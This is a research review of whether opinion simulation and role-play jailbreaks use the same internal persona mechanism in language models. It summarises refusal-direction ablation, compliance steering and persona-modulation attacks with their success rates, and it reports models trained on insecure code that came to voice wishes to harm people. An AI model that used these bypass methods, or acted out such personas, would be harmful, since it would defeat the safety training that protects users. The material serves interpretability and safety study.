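# Do Survey Simulation and Role-Play Jailbreaks Use the Same Persona Mechanism in Language Models?

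## Two uses of the instruction to act as someone

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and users can tell it to answer as somebody else. In opinion simulation, also called silicon sampling, a pollster might ask it to answer a question about Social Security as a 62-year-old Republican from Ohio would. In a role-play attack, a user might ask it to play a story character who ignores all rules, then give that character a request the model would normally refuse. Prompts that get a model to answer such requests are called "jailbreaks", and role-play attacks are one of several kinds. Opinion simulation and role-play attacks both depend on a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a given person, group or role. The persona is the character whose words the model produces. By default, it is the Assistant persona, the helpful AI character familiar from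 commercial chatbots.

It is an open question whether the same internal mechanism produces both effects. Taking on any character might put the model into a common state in which it voices opinions unlike its usual ones and also drops its usual refusals. Or the two practices might share little beyond the form of the instruction. In that case, the model would draw on what it has learned about Ohio Republicans when simulating a survey, while some separate process would weaken refusal in a jailbreak. The mechanisms could also partly overlap.

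The answer has practical consequences for survey researchers. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), a sceptic's account, counts multiple startups and hundreds of research papers devoted to silicon sampling. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups of hundreds or thousands of simulated voters as a coming tool for political campaigns. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially frequent errors for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. These errors could come from gaps in the model's information about people, or from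 the way it simulates a character. If safety training acts on the mechanism that produces simulated respondents, a new version of a model could give different survey results even when public opinion has not changed.

People who build safeguards face a trade-off if survey simulation and role-play jailbreaks use the same mechanism. A defence that holds the model to its Assistant persona would block some attacks, but it would also spoil simulated respondents, fiction and much ordinary role-play. If the mechanisms are separate, a defence could target the attacks without affecting simulated respondents.

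### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the usual simplified description. Each layer adds two things to the list at every position. An attention step brings in information from the tokens up to that point, and a small network (the "MLP") then transforms what has gathered there. If x is the list for one token at the start of a layer:

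- after attention: x̃ = x + Attention(x and the lists before it)
- at the start of the next layer: x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The list of numbers at one layer is called an activation. Zhong and Li (2026) worked with two small open models in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. For each token, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has an activation of 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has one of 3,584 numbers at each of its 28 layers.

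A persona prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights. The words "Republican" and "Ohio" alter the activations at later positions through attention, which changes how probable "agree" is relative to "disagree" as the answer to a survey question. The description of a rule-breaking character works in the same way. The question of a shared mechanism is therefore whether the two prompts change the activations in similar ways, and whether the similar parts of the change cause the behaviour.

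### Directions, probes and steering

A list of 4,096 numbers can represent a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a line in this space along which some property of the text or of the model's behaviour varies. The most common way to find one is to take the difference in means. To get a direction for politeness, a researcher runs the model on a set of polite texts and a set of rude ones, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts the rude average from the polite one. This method is crude because if the polite texts are also longer, the direction will reflect length as well as politeness. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the two sets otherwise match.

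A probe predicts a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of the activations, w · x + b. The researcher fits the weights on labeled examples and then tests the probe on new ones. If a probe can distinguish simulated Republicans from simulated Democrats, the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it.

Steering tests whether a model uses a direction v in its activations. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations, x′ = x + αv, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the behaviour changes. The opposite operation, ablation, subtracts the part of each activation that lies along v. If adding v changes the answers and adding a random direction of the same length does not, then v has some influence on the behaviour. However, strong steering can push activations to values that no ordinary prompt would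 produce, so a successful steering experiment does not establish that a persona prompt changes behaviour in the same way.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0. In 4,096 dimensions, unlike in two, randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosines scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

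Zhong and Li extracted one direction for a compliant character and another for refusal, and found a cosine between them of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Every comparison with a random direction gave a cosine below 0.045 in size. The compliant character's direction therefore points slightly away from refusal, by more than chance would give, but it is very far from being the opposite of refusal. How much a value like −0.18 means is a matter of judgement, because random directions are a lenient standard. The activations of real text are concentrated in a fraction of the available dimensions, so two directions taken from real text tend to overlap somewhat whatever they represent.

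### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completing an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. It answers the question only incidentally, while predicting how the document is likely to continue.

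The second stage is post-training, which Lambert divides into three kinds of optimisation. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format from example conversations. Preference fine-tuning adjusts the model towards responses that people rate more highly, and it has a large effect on style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then improves performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. During post-training, developers also teach the model to decline harmful requests. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a base model can play many characters by predicting what each would say, and post-training teaches it to play one in particular, the Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the same idea into a general hypothesis about chatbots.

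Arditi and colleagues gave the best-known account of how refusal is represented inside post-trained models. They studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, taking the difference between each model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Ablating it made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. The researchers concluded that one direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

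Later work has complicated this picture. According to the summary of the field in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. The second finding matters for role-play because a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal that would normally follow. A successful attack therefore doesn't show that the model misrepresented the request as harmless.

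Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied reasons for refusing that go beyond safety. They computed 11 directions for cases such as hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along each direction had much the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, from citing a policy to asking for more detail. Ablation was more selective than steering, since the model still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety after the researchers removed the safety direction. "The refusal direction" is still a useful name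 for the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but that contrast does not account for every kind of refusal. A simulated respondent who will not state an opinion may be declining for a reason it misses.

### Where the two practices came from

The idea of the simulated respondent goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, a preprint that appeared in a journal the following year. They used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2020. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory giving race, gender, age, ideology, party and a few other facts. They ended it with an unfinished sentence about voting in that year's election, and recorded how probable the model made each candidate's name. The reasoning behind the method is statistical. If V is a vote and B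 a backstory, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B), summed over all backstories.

Internet text over-represents some kinds of people, so the model's own distribution of backgrounds, P(B), doesn't match the electorate's. The researchers therefore took P(B) from the survey and used the model only to estimate P(V | B), the probability that a person with a given background votes a certain way.

The simulated votes closely matched the real ones. GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney an average probability of 0.391 in 2012, compared with 0.404 among the survey's respondents, and the errors for the next two elections were 4.5 and 6 percentage points. Across respondents, the correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. Much of this accuracy probably comes from party affiliation, which the backstory included. The correlation was 0.99 or higher for strong partisans but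 only 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 in the three elections for independents with no leaning. Argyle and colleagues attributed these low correlations to how hard such voters are to predict by any method. They claimed accuracy only for groups and did not expect the model to reproduce individuals.

Persona attacks appeared in research at about the same time. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, tested whether assigning a model a character inclined to comply would get it to answer requests it otherwise refused. Across 43 categories of harmful content, the share of GPT-4's answers that an automatic classifier marked as harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.5%. The same prompts, written with GPT-4, raised the share to 61.0% in Anthropic's Claude 2 and to 35.9% in Vicuna, an open model. The classifier missed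 about a third of harmful answers in a check against human labels, so the true rates were probably higher. The models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how current ones would respond. The study also compared a persona prompt with no such prompt, so it shows that the whole prompt raised the rate but not how much of the increase came from the character.

The two founding studies are hard to compare because they used different kinds of model. The survey study used the original GPT-3, which had no Assistant persona and had not been trained to refuse requests. The model continued a text written in the first person, without being instructed to act as anyone. Shah and colleagues attacked post-trained models, in which a new character had to displace the Assistant persona.

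Opinion simulation soon moved to post-trained models. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used the chat model GPT-3.5 and drew each attribute at random from the survey's overall distribution instead of copying real respondents. In ten repetitions, between 56.6 and 58.0% of their simulated voters chose Joe Biden in 2020, against 58.9% in the survey. The match on ten policy and social questions was much less consistent, and was worst on average for Black respondents. Sun and colleagues put the description of the person in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation before the user's first message. Shah and colleagues had put their characters in the same place for GPT-4 and Vicuna. The two practices now had the same outward form, so it became sensible to ask whether they also had the same inner workings.

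### Three senses of "persona"

Researchers use the word "persona" for things that a model may well represent in different ways. Existing surveys classify them for purposes other than studying mechanism. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) separates role-playing, where the model takes on a persona, from personalization, where it adapts to the user's persona. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) distinguishes demographic personas, well-known characters, and profiles of individual users. Its demographic class includes occupations, ethnic groups and personality types. That grouping is reasonable for a catalogue of applications, but a study of mechanism needs to distinguish traits, roles, and people described by their attributes.

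A trait is a disposition such as being compliant, hostile or patient. Zhong and Li got their compliant direction by instructing a model to show the trait, instructing it to show the reverse, and taking the difference in means. The direction includes no age, job or home state. Compliance is also an unusual trait to test, because a compliant character refuses less almost by definition. Its effect on refusal would therefore be weaker evidence about characters in general than the same effect from, say, patience.

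A role is a recognisable type of character, such as a consultant or a pirate. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, asked each the same 240 questions, and averaged the activations over the answers. In Qwen 3 32B, the consultant was close to the default Assistant, and the pirate was among the roles least like it. They separately ran 240 traits through the same procedure, although roles also imply traits, and a pirate is presumably less conscientious than a consultant. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured both roles and traits in one set of texts, 1,652 pieces of advice written by people. Replies labelled "Technician" leaned towards the roles of mathematician and statistician, while "Doomer" replies were more impolite and apathetic than "Stoic" ones. The paper treats these patterns as exploratory.

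The third sense is a person described by demographic attributes, like the respondents of Argyle and colleagues or the 62-year-old from Ohio. The model has to infer the person's opinions from these attributes. The description usually includes nothing about temperament, and nothing at all about willingness to break rules. By contrast, the character in a role-play attack is presented as a role, but the part that matters may be the disregard for rules that comes with it.

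Actual prompts mix the three. A backstory that mentions ideology and feelings about the flag partly describes a trait, and a request for "a stubborn retired pharmacist from Ohio" combines all three. Experiments on model internals have mostly isolated one at a time. For example, the cosine of −0.18 between the compliant and refusal directions in Llama concerns only a trait. To learn how describing an Ohio Republican affects refusal, someone has to extract a direction from demographic prompts and test it in the same model.

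## What a shared mechanism would mean and how to test for it

The result of such an experiment would depend on what a persona prompt does to a model, and there are several possible accounts. On the single-speaker account, the model has one representation of who is speaking, which determines both the opinions it voices and the requests it refuses. On the departure account, every persona prompt moves the model away from the Assistant, but the consequences depend on the character it moves to. On the second-order simulation account, the Assistant persona stays in place and portrays someone else, as an actor would. On the task-framing account, role-play attacks work mainly through the fictional scenario and instructions that compete with safety training, so the character hardly matters.

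### The persona selection model

The single-speaker account draws on the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026. They argue that because people wrote most of the text base models learn from, predicting it well requires some model of what those people know, want and intend. For example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David. David writes a lukewarm one because he wants the same job. Post-training can therefore produce a helpful assistant by adjusting a character the model can already simulate, which is a smaller change than building new behaviour from nothing. Marks and colleagues compare this to the way evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones to many uses.

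On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Let h be a hypothesis about its character. If developers train the model to give response y to input x, then in the simplest version

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) P(h)

Hypotheses under which y was likely gain weight, and the others lose it. A persona prompt fits the same scheme, although Marks and colleagues were writing about the Assistant and not about survey respondents. Let p be the prompt, q the question that follows and c a possible speaker. If the question itself reveals nothing about the speaker,

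P(answer | p, q) = Σ P(answer | c, q) P(c | p), summed over all speakers.

If the mechanism is shared, a survey answer such as "Agree" and a refusal both depend on P(c | p), so anything that changes this term should change both. A simulated Ohio Republican should refuse about as often as the model predicts such a person would, and a fictional smuggler should refuse less often than a fictional judge.

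Some of the evidence comes from training. Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states. These results make sense if the model infers what sort of person would behave in the trained way. The wider change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing bad code on request reveals little about someone's character. Other evidence comes from how chatbots talk, as when Claude explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors". Researchers also found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it raised or lowered misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues caution that representations carried over from pre-training may simply be easier to find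 than new ones.

Most of these results predate the persona selection model, so they show that it fits known facts, which is weaker evidence than predicting new ones. *Story Imprinting* (2026) later tested the model by training language models on stories whose characters reacted to the same trigger in opposing ways. The Assistant took on the behaviour of the character who resembled it more. The same pattern appeared in other personas set by a system prompt, and in base models given a persona through examples. This supports the idea that the Assistant is one persona among many.

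Marks and colleagues are confident that the persona selection model is an important part of how chatbots work, but unsure how much it leaves out. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and only play-acts the Assistant, which they illustrate with a masked monster called a shoggoth. At the other, the network resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals. Between the two, a simple "router" might choose among characters to serve a goal none of them has. They also leave open whether heavier post-training will make future models less persona-like.

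One of their own experiments shows that a post-trained model is not a pure simulator. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task the Assistant tends to prefer and a harmful one it tends to avoid. Although the model was writing as the user, not the Assistant, it chose the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model typically split them about evenly. One explanation is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in every character the model produces.

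The persona selection model is weakest at explaining refusal. Few internal features appear only after post-training (under 1% in one study), but those that do often relate to refusal. Marks and colleagues also allow that post-training might add something like a content filter that screens every character's words alike. They think that some attacks, which use near-gibberish strings found by automatic search, exploit faults in the network rather than suggest a different character. One can therefore accept the persona selection model and still doubt that surveys and jailbreaks share a mechanism.

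### Leaving the Assistant, or portraying someone else

The departure account treats distance from the default Assistant and the choice of character as separate parts of how a model represents the speaker. Lu and colleagues found a similar division in the principal components of their role vectors, the axes along which roles differ most. The leading axis ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the three models they studied placed roles along it similarly, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant lay within 3% of one end. On each of the next nine axes it was far from either end, so those axes separate characters from one another more than from the Assistant. If moving away from the Assistant weakens refusal by itself, even a harmless survey persona should refuse slightly less than the default model. A rule-breaking character should refuse much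 less, because its content adds to the effect.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that post-trained models gave more uniform survey answers than their base models. It offers second-order simulation as a hypothesis to explain this, in which the model simulates the Assistant simulating the respondent, and so produces the Assistant's idea of an Ohio Republican. It also names a simpler alternative, that post-training narrows the range of outputs without involving a persona. If the Assistant does stay in place, survey personas should refuse the same requests it does. A successful jailbreak would have to displace the Assistant or present the harmful answer as part of an acceptable performance.

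Whether the Assistant persists during role-play may depend on the role. Lu and colleagues observed that models playing a lawyer or a researcher typically still identified themselves as an AI. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the Assistant inside role-play using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. They had Google's small Gemma-3-4B reply to emotional messages as itself and as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They also had it write stories. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five speakers. With one exception, features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from the stories. Role-play also activated features for immersed, theatrical speech that were rare in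 ordinary replies.

A role-played character in this model thus seems to keep part of the Assistant and add something to it, which is closer to second-order simulation than to a complete change of speaker. But the stories are an imperfect comparison. A request for a story involves no upset user, so there was little to activate a feature for comforting the user. The four characters were also harmless, and none was a survey respondent.

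Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, looked for signs of the Assistant in how models behave during role-play. They had six models act out 40 stories and, at 3,846 decisions, compared the character's action with the model's default, which was its choice when they removed the persona and left only a name, a location and factual memories. The default fit the persona about three times in four, and the persona changed the outcome in fewer than one case in five. Where the character's action and the default disagreed, the default was more cautious. But when a persona called for crossing a line, for example by threat or deception, five of the six models had the character do so about four times in five.

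Second-order simulation, in which the Assistant portrays a character, would produce an underlying cautious default in every character. So would persona leakage, in which the character takes on some of the Assistant's traits. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish the two.

The task-framing account concerns only attacks, so opinion simulation could still work in any of the ways described above. A role-play attack usually contains a scenario, a task and rules for the answer as well as a character. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tested such parts in all eight combinations and found that the persona added least. If this holds generally, an attack should work almost as well without its character, and a survey persona on its own should leave refusal unchanged.

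### A toy example

Suppose that a model's state has only two coordinates, departure from the Assistant and content of the character, and that the default Assistant sits at (0, 0). Moving away from the Assistant lowers the first coordinate. On the second, law-abiding characters are positive and rule-breakers negative. A survey persona shifts the state by s = (−2, +3), and an attack persona shifts it by a = (−2, −3). Then

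s · a = (−2)(−2) + (3)(−3) = −5

|s| = |a| = √13

cos(s, a) = −5/13 ≈ −0.38

The two personas share the whole departure component, and adding (+2, 0) cancels it in both. A researcher who looked only at the cosine might conclude that the personas have nothing in common.

Now suppose the model refuses a harmful request whenever its two coordinates add up to more than −4. The Assistant, with a sum of 0, and the survey persona, with a sum of +1, both refuse, while the attack persona, with a sum of −5, complies. Adding (+2, 0) raises the attack persona's sum to −3, so it refuses again. The same correction moves the survey persona to (0, +3), which will change its answers if opinions depend on departure as well as content. This example illustrates the departure account and the trade-off it implies for defences.

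A high cosine can mislead too. Add a third coordinate for the format of the prompt, such as a system message that assigns a role. Let one persona shift the state by (0, +3, +9) and another by (0, −3, +9). Neither departs from the Assistant, and their contents are opposite, yet

cos = (−9 + 81) / (9 + 81) = 0.8

All of the agreement comes from the format. A neutral prompt in the same format would shift the state by (0, 0, +9), and subtracting that shift from both personas would change their cosine to −1. Real studies use similar controls. Lu and colleagues included system prompts telling the model to respond as itself when they measured the default Assistant, and Danilov and colleagues discarded many features that disappeared when they reworded the instructions.

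The choice of baseline can also make personas look similar. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) notes that researchers often define each persona by its difference from the Assistant. Suppose that a, b and m are activations of equal length at right angles to one another, where m belongs to the Assistant. The differences a − m and b − m both contain −m, so their cosine similarity is 1/2 even though a and b are unrelated. Any two texts unlike the Assistant's, such as a weather report and a recipe, would share this component. A comparison between survey and attack personas therefore needs ordinary text unlike the Assistant's as a control.

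### Tests from weakest to strongest

Comparing directions is the weakest test, even with good controls. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) constructed a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one. Ablating either direction still reduced the other's presence in later layers, because a right angle guarantees independence only at the edited layer. Their stricter criterion for independence requires that ablating one direction leave the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. Different directions can also have the same effect, as *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports for safety refusals. Zhong and Li's compliant direction overlapped only slightly with the refusal direction in Llama, yet steering with it cut the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%.

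A probe that transfers is better evidence. A researcher could train one on survey personas to predict how far their answers differ from the Assistant's, then check whether its readings on attack personas predict compliance. Success would mean that the model encodes similar information in the same way for both. The personas have to be varied, since transfer between two near-identical characters would be weak evidence. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which tested a preference probe across personas, chose varied ones by grouping candidates with similar preferences and taking one from each group. However, a probe that transfers may still be detecting the prompt format.

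An intervention that changes both survey answers and refusals is even stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, if random directions of the same size don't have the same effect. This control is necessary but easy to pass. In *Angular Steering* (2025), steering with random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. A more serious problem is that a vector meant to change opinions may also contain some of the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that this overlap predicted the effect of steering on safety in most of the models tested. Removing the overlap reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, possibly because refusal has more than one dimension.

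The outcome also needs careful measurement. When Zhong and Li steered Llama towards compliance, 42.2% of the responses bypassed refusal but 56.2% were degenerate, so most of the fall in refusals came from degenerate output rather than useful answers. They then removed the compliant direction at the layer where they had added it, and refusal returned to 96.8%, but this is close to automatic because the second edit undoes the first. Removing the direction two layers later is a more informative test. That brought refusal back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left it at 1.6%. Edits that restore refusal can also make models refuse harmless requests, as some of those tried by Chowdhury and colleagues did.

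The strongest test is a crossed experiment that runs survey personas and attack personas through the same model under the same intervention. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) shows why each persona needs more than one task. In its example, a persona with a high or low appetite for risk chooses between sales regions, where risk matters, and between phone-case colours, where it should not. A model that ignored the persona could also make stable colour choices, and only a change in the sales choice can rule that out.

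Applied to the present question, this means that both kinds of persona answer opinion questions and both receive requests that the model would normally refuse, all in the same prompt format. The researcher then pushes the activations towards the Assistant and repeats the runs with random directions. An additional condition keeps the attack's scenario and instructions but removes its character. The four accounts lead to different expectations:

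| Account | Survey persona receives a harmful request | Attack without its character | Activations pushed towards the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single speaker | Refuses as such a person would | Mostly fails | Opinions and refusals change together |
| Departure | Refuses slightly less than the Assistant | Loses much of its force | Refusal returns, and survey answers become less distinct |
| Second-order simulation | Refuses as the Assistant does | Works if the fiction still makes the answer acceptable | Survey answers change little |
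| Task framing | Refuses as the Assistant does | Works almost as well | Refusal changes little |

The single-speaker and departure accounts are the hardest to tell apart, because under either one a single intervention could change both behaviours. Having the model play scrupulously law-abiding characters, such as a fictional judge, would help. The judge should refuse somewhat less often than the default model if leaving the Assistant persona itself reduces refusals, as the departure account holds, but at least as often if only the speaker's character matters, as the single-speaker account holds.

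## How models behave as survey respondents, and when they refuse

The accounts also imply different amounts of variation in ordinary survey answers. If a model takes on the respondent's identity, a hundred simulated Republicans should disagree with each other roughly as often as a hundred real ones do. If the Assistant only portrays Republicans, all hundred answers may reflect one idea of what a Republican thinks.

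### Emulation and estimation

Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish two ways to predict public opinion with a model. In emulation, the model answers as one respondent at a time, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of a group would choose each option. The model speaks as someone else only in emulation, so comparing the two methods helps separate what it knows about a group from how well it plays a member of that group.

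The researchers took 59 four-option questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. They tested three pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version, under seven conditions. One condition gave no description of the respondent. The other six described the respondent as a Democrat, a Republican, very liberal, very conservative, high-income or Protestant. For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, and another language model matched the answers to the four options.

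One measure of error was the total variation distance. If h is the share of real respondents who chose an option and m is the share of simulated ones,

distance = ½ Σ |h − m|, summed over the options.

Suppose that real answers split 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and simulated answers split 70, 20, 10 and 0%. The distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.3, so 30% of the simulated answers would have to change for the two to match. The average errors over the seven conditions were:

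| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation in every condition, while the post-trained models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs. But the base models still emulated poorly, with an error about the same as the 0.271 that would result from assigning 25% to every option. They did better on a second measure that takes the order of the options into account, which suggests that their errors were often near misses. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimation, had an error of 0.142.

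The post-trained models therefore had more accurate information about these groups than their simulated respondents showed. They also distorted the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of the six described groups and compared it with the distance between the real groups. In base models, the simulated differences were about 70% as large as the real ones. In post-trained models, they were about twice as large, and they reflected less accurately which groups were close and which were far apart.

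The researchers interpret the doubling as a sign of stereotyped personas, but it could also come from a loss of variety within each group. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement, so the distance between them is 0.2. A model that always gives each group's most common answer will have every Democrat agree and every Republican disagree, for a distance of 1. If 55% of Republicans agreed instead, the same model would have everyone agree, and the difference would disappear. It would exaggerate some differences and erase others without any exaggerated idea of what Republicans believe.

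### A persona bottleneck or a general loss of diversity

Post-trained models did give less varied answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues found 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word phrases between post-trained models' answers as between base models' answers, even after raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. The second-order simulation hypothesis would explain the lost variety, because it holds that all the respondents are produced by one character, the Assistant. It would also explain the better estimates, since a helpful assistant asked a factual question about public opinion answers from what it knows.

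But the base and post-trained models received different prompts, which may explain some of the gap between them. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had just stated an attribute, such as being a Democrat. The post-trained models were told to generate the response that a person with that attribute would give, which already asks for a portrayal. Giving a post-trained model the same interview to continue would help check this.

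Tasks with no respondent to portray support the simpler rival explanation, a general loss of diversity. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it to avoid 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. They also asked it to output A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A every time, but it gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution in one answer.

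Raising the temperature cannot easily repair this. If z is the score that the model gives an option before choosing, the odds of A over B at temperature T are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

On some tasks, the difference in scores between the favoured answer and the next was more than 14. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 14 makes the favoured answer about 1.2 million times as likely as the next. To get odds of 70 to 30, the temperature would have to be 14 / ln(70/30), or about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

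Jang and colleagues also traced when the problem arises. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the average error on such tasks rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after the three successive stages of post-training. A Qwen model trained further on computer code was about as good at sampling as its base, while the version trained to follow instructions was much worse. These results identify post-training as a cause, but they don't settle which explanation is right, because both predict that post-training will reduce variety. A defender of the bottleneck explanation could add that the Assistant was also speaking in the random-number task, and that 42 is the number it gives most often. But the task does show that answers can collapse without the Assistant having to portray a second person.

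The same thing happened in simulated surveys. Jang and colleagues combined 20 opinion questions with five personas, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked GPT-4o each of the 100 combinations 50 times. For 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical. This is a fault because silicon sampling treats each call as a new draw from the people who fit the description, and six attributes fit thousands of people who disagree with one another. Identical answers would be fine if each description identified one person, since a real person would usually repeat an answer.

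On a larger set of 100 questions, adding up the answers of 100 personas gave an average error of 0.46 against the real Pew results, while asking the model once for the whole distribution gave 0.22. Building the personas from people who had answered each question did not help. Varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt lowered the personas' error to 0.36 and made the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans follow the real gap more closely. The simulated respondents often changed their answers when the options were reordered, which people with settled views mostly would not do, so their opinions depended partly on the format of the question.

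### How fully a model adopts a respondent

Even a simulation that gets every percentage right can contain implausible respondents. Suppose half the public agrees with two statements and the other half rejects both. A simulation that draws the two answers independently will reproduce the 50% agreement on each statement, but half of its respondents will hold a combination of views that no real person holds.

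*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measures how well simulated respondents cover the range of real ones. It treats each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point and calculates the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. The respondent coverage gap is the 95th percentile of those distances divided by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real respondent to the nearest other real respondent. A value of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the public as well as another sample of real people would.

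On two American surveys, the six models tested scored between 1.20 and 1.37, where lower is better. In the main comparison, all six did worse than a simple baseline that drew every answer independently from the human percentages, which scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. The baseline had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the same people they used for the test. When they corrected the models' percentages on each question to match the human ones, the models did slightly better than the baseline. The simulated respondents' answers therefore fit together better than chance would produce, though less well than real people's.

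The models failed in two ways. Some, such as Llama-3.3-70B, produced respondents close to common types and missed unusual people. Others, such as Qwen3.5-9B on the election survey, produced combinations of answers far from those of anyone in the sample. Part of the problem may have been that the prompt for each question included at most three of the respondent's earlier answers. Including all of them reduced the gap for every model on both surveys, but no model reached the human level.

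Simulated answers still lack variety, even with newer models and longer persona descriptions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6-sol and five other models 640 Korean personas, each with a written life story as well as demographic details. On an original survey questionnaire, two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

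In the same study, GPT-6-sol with no persona missed the real level of support for a policy by an average of 41 percentage points. Telling it that it was a Korean citizen reduced the error to 39 points, and adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30. Adding the life story did not reduce it further. The model was also poor at predicting which groups were more supportive. In 110 comparisons between groups, it was right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties.

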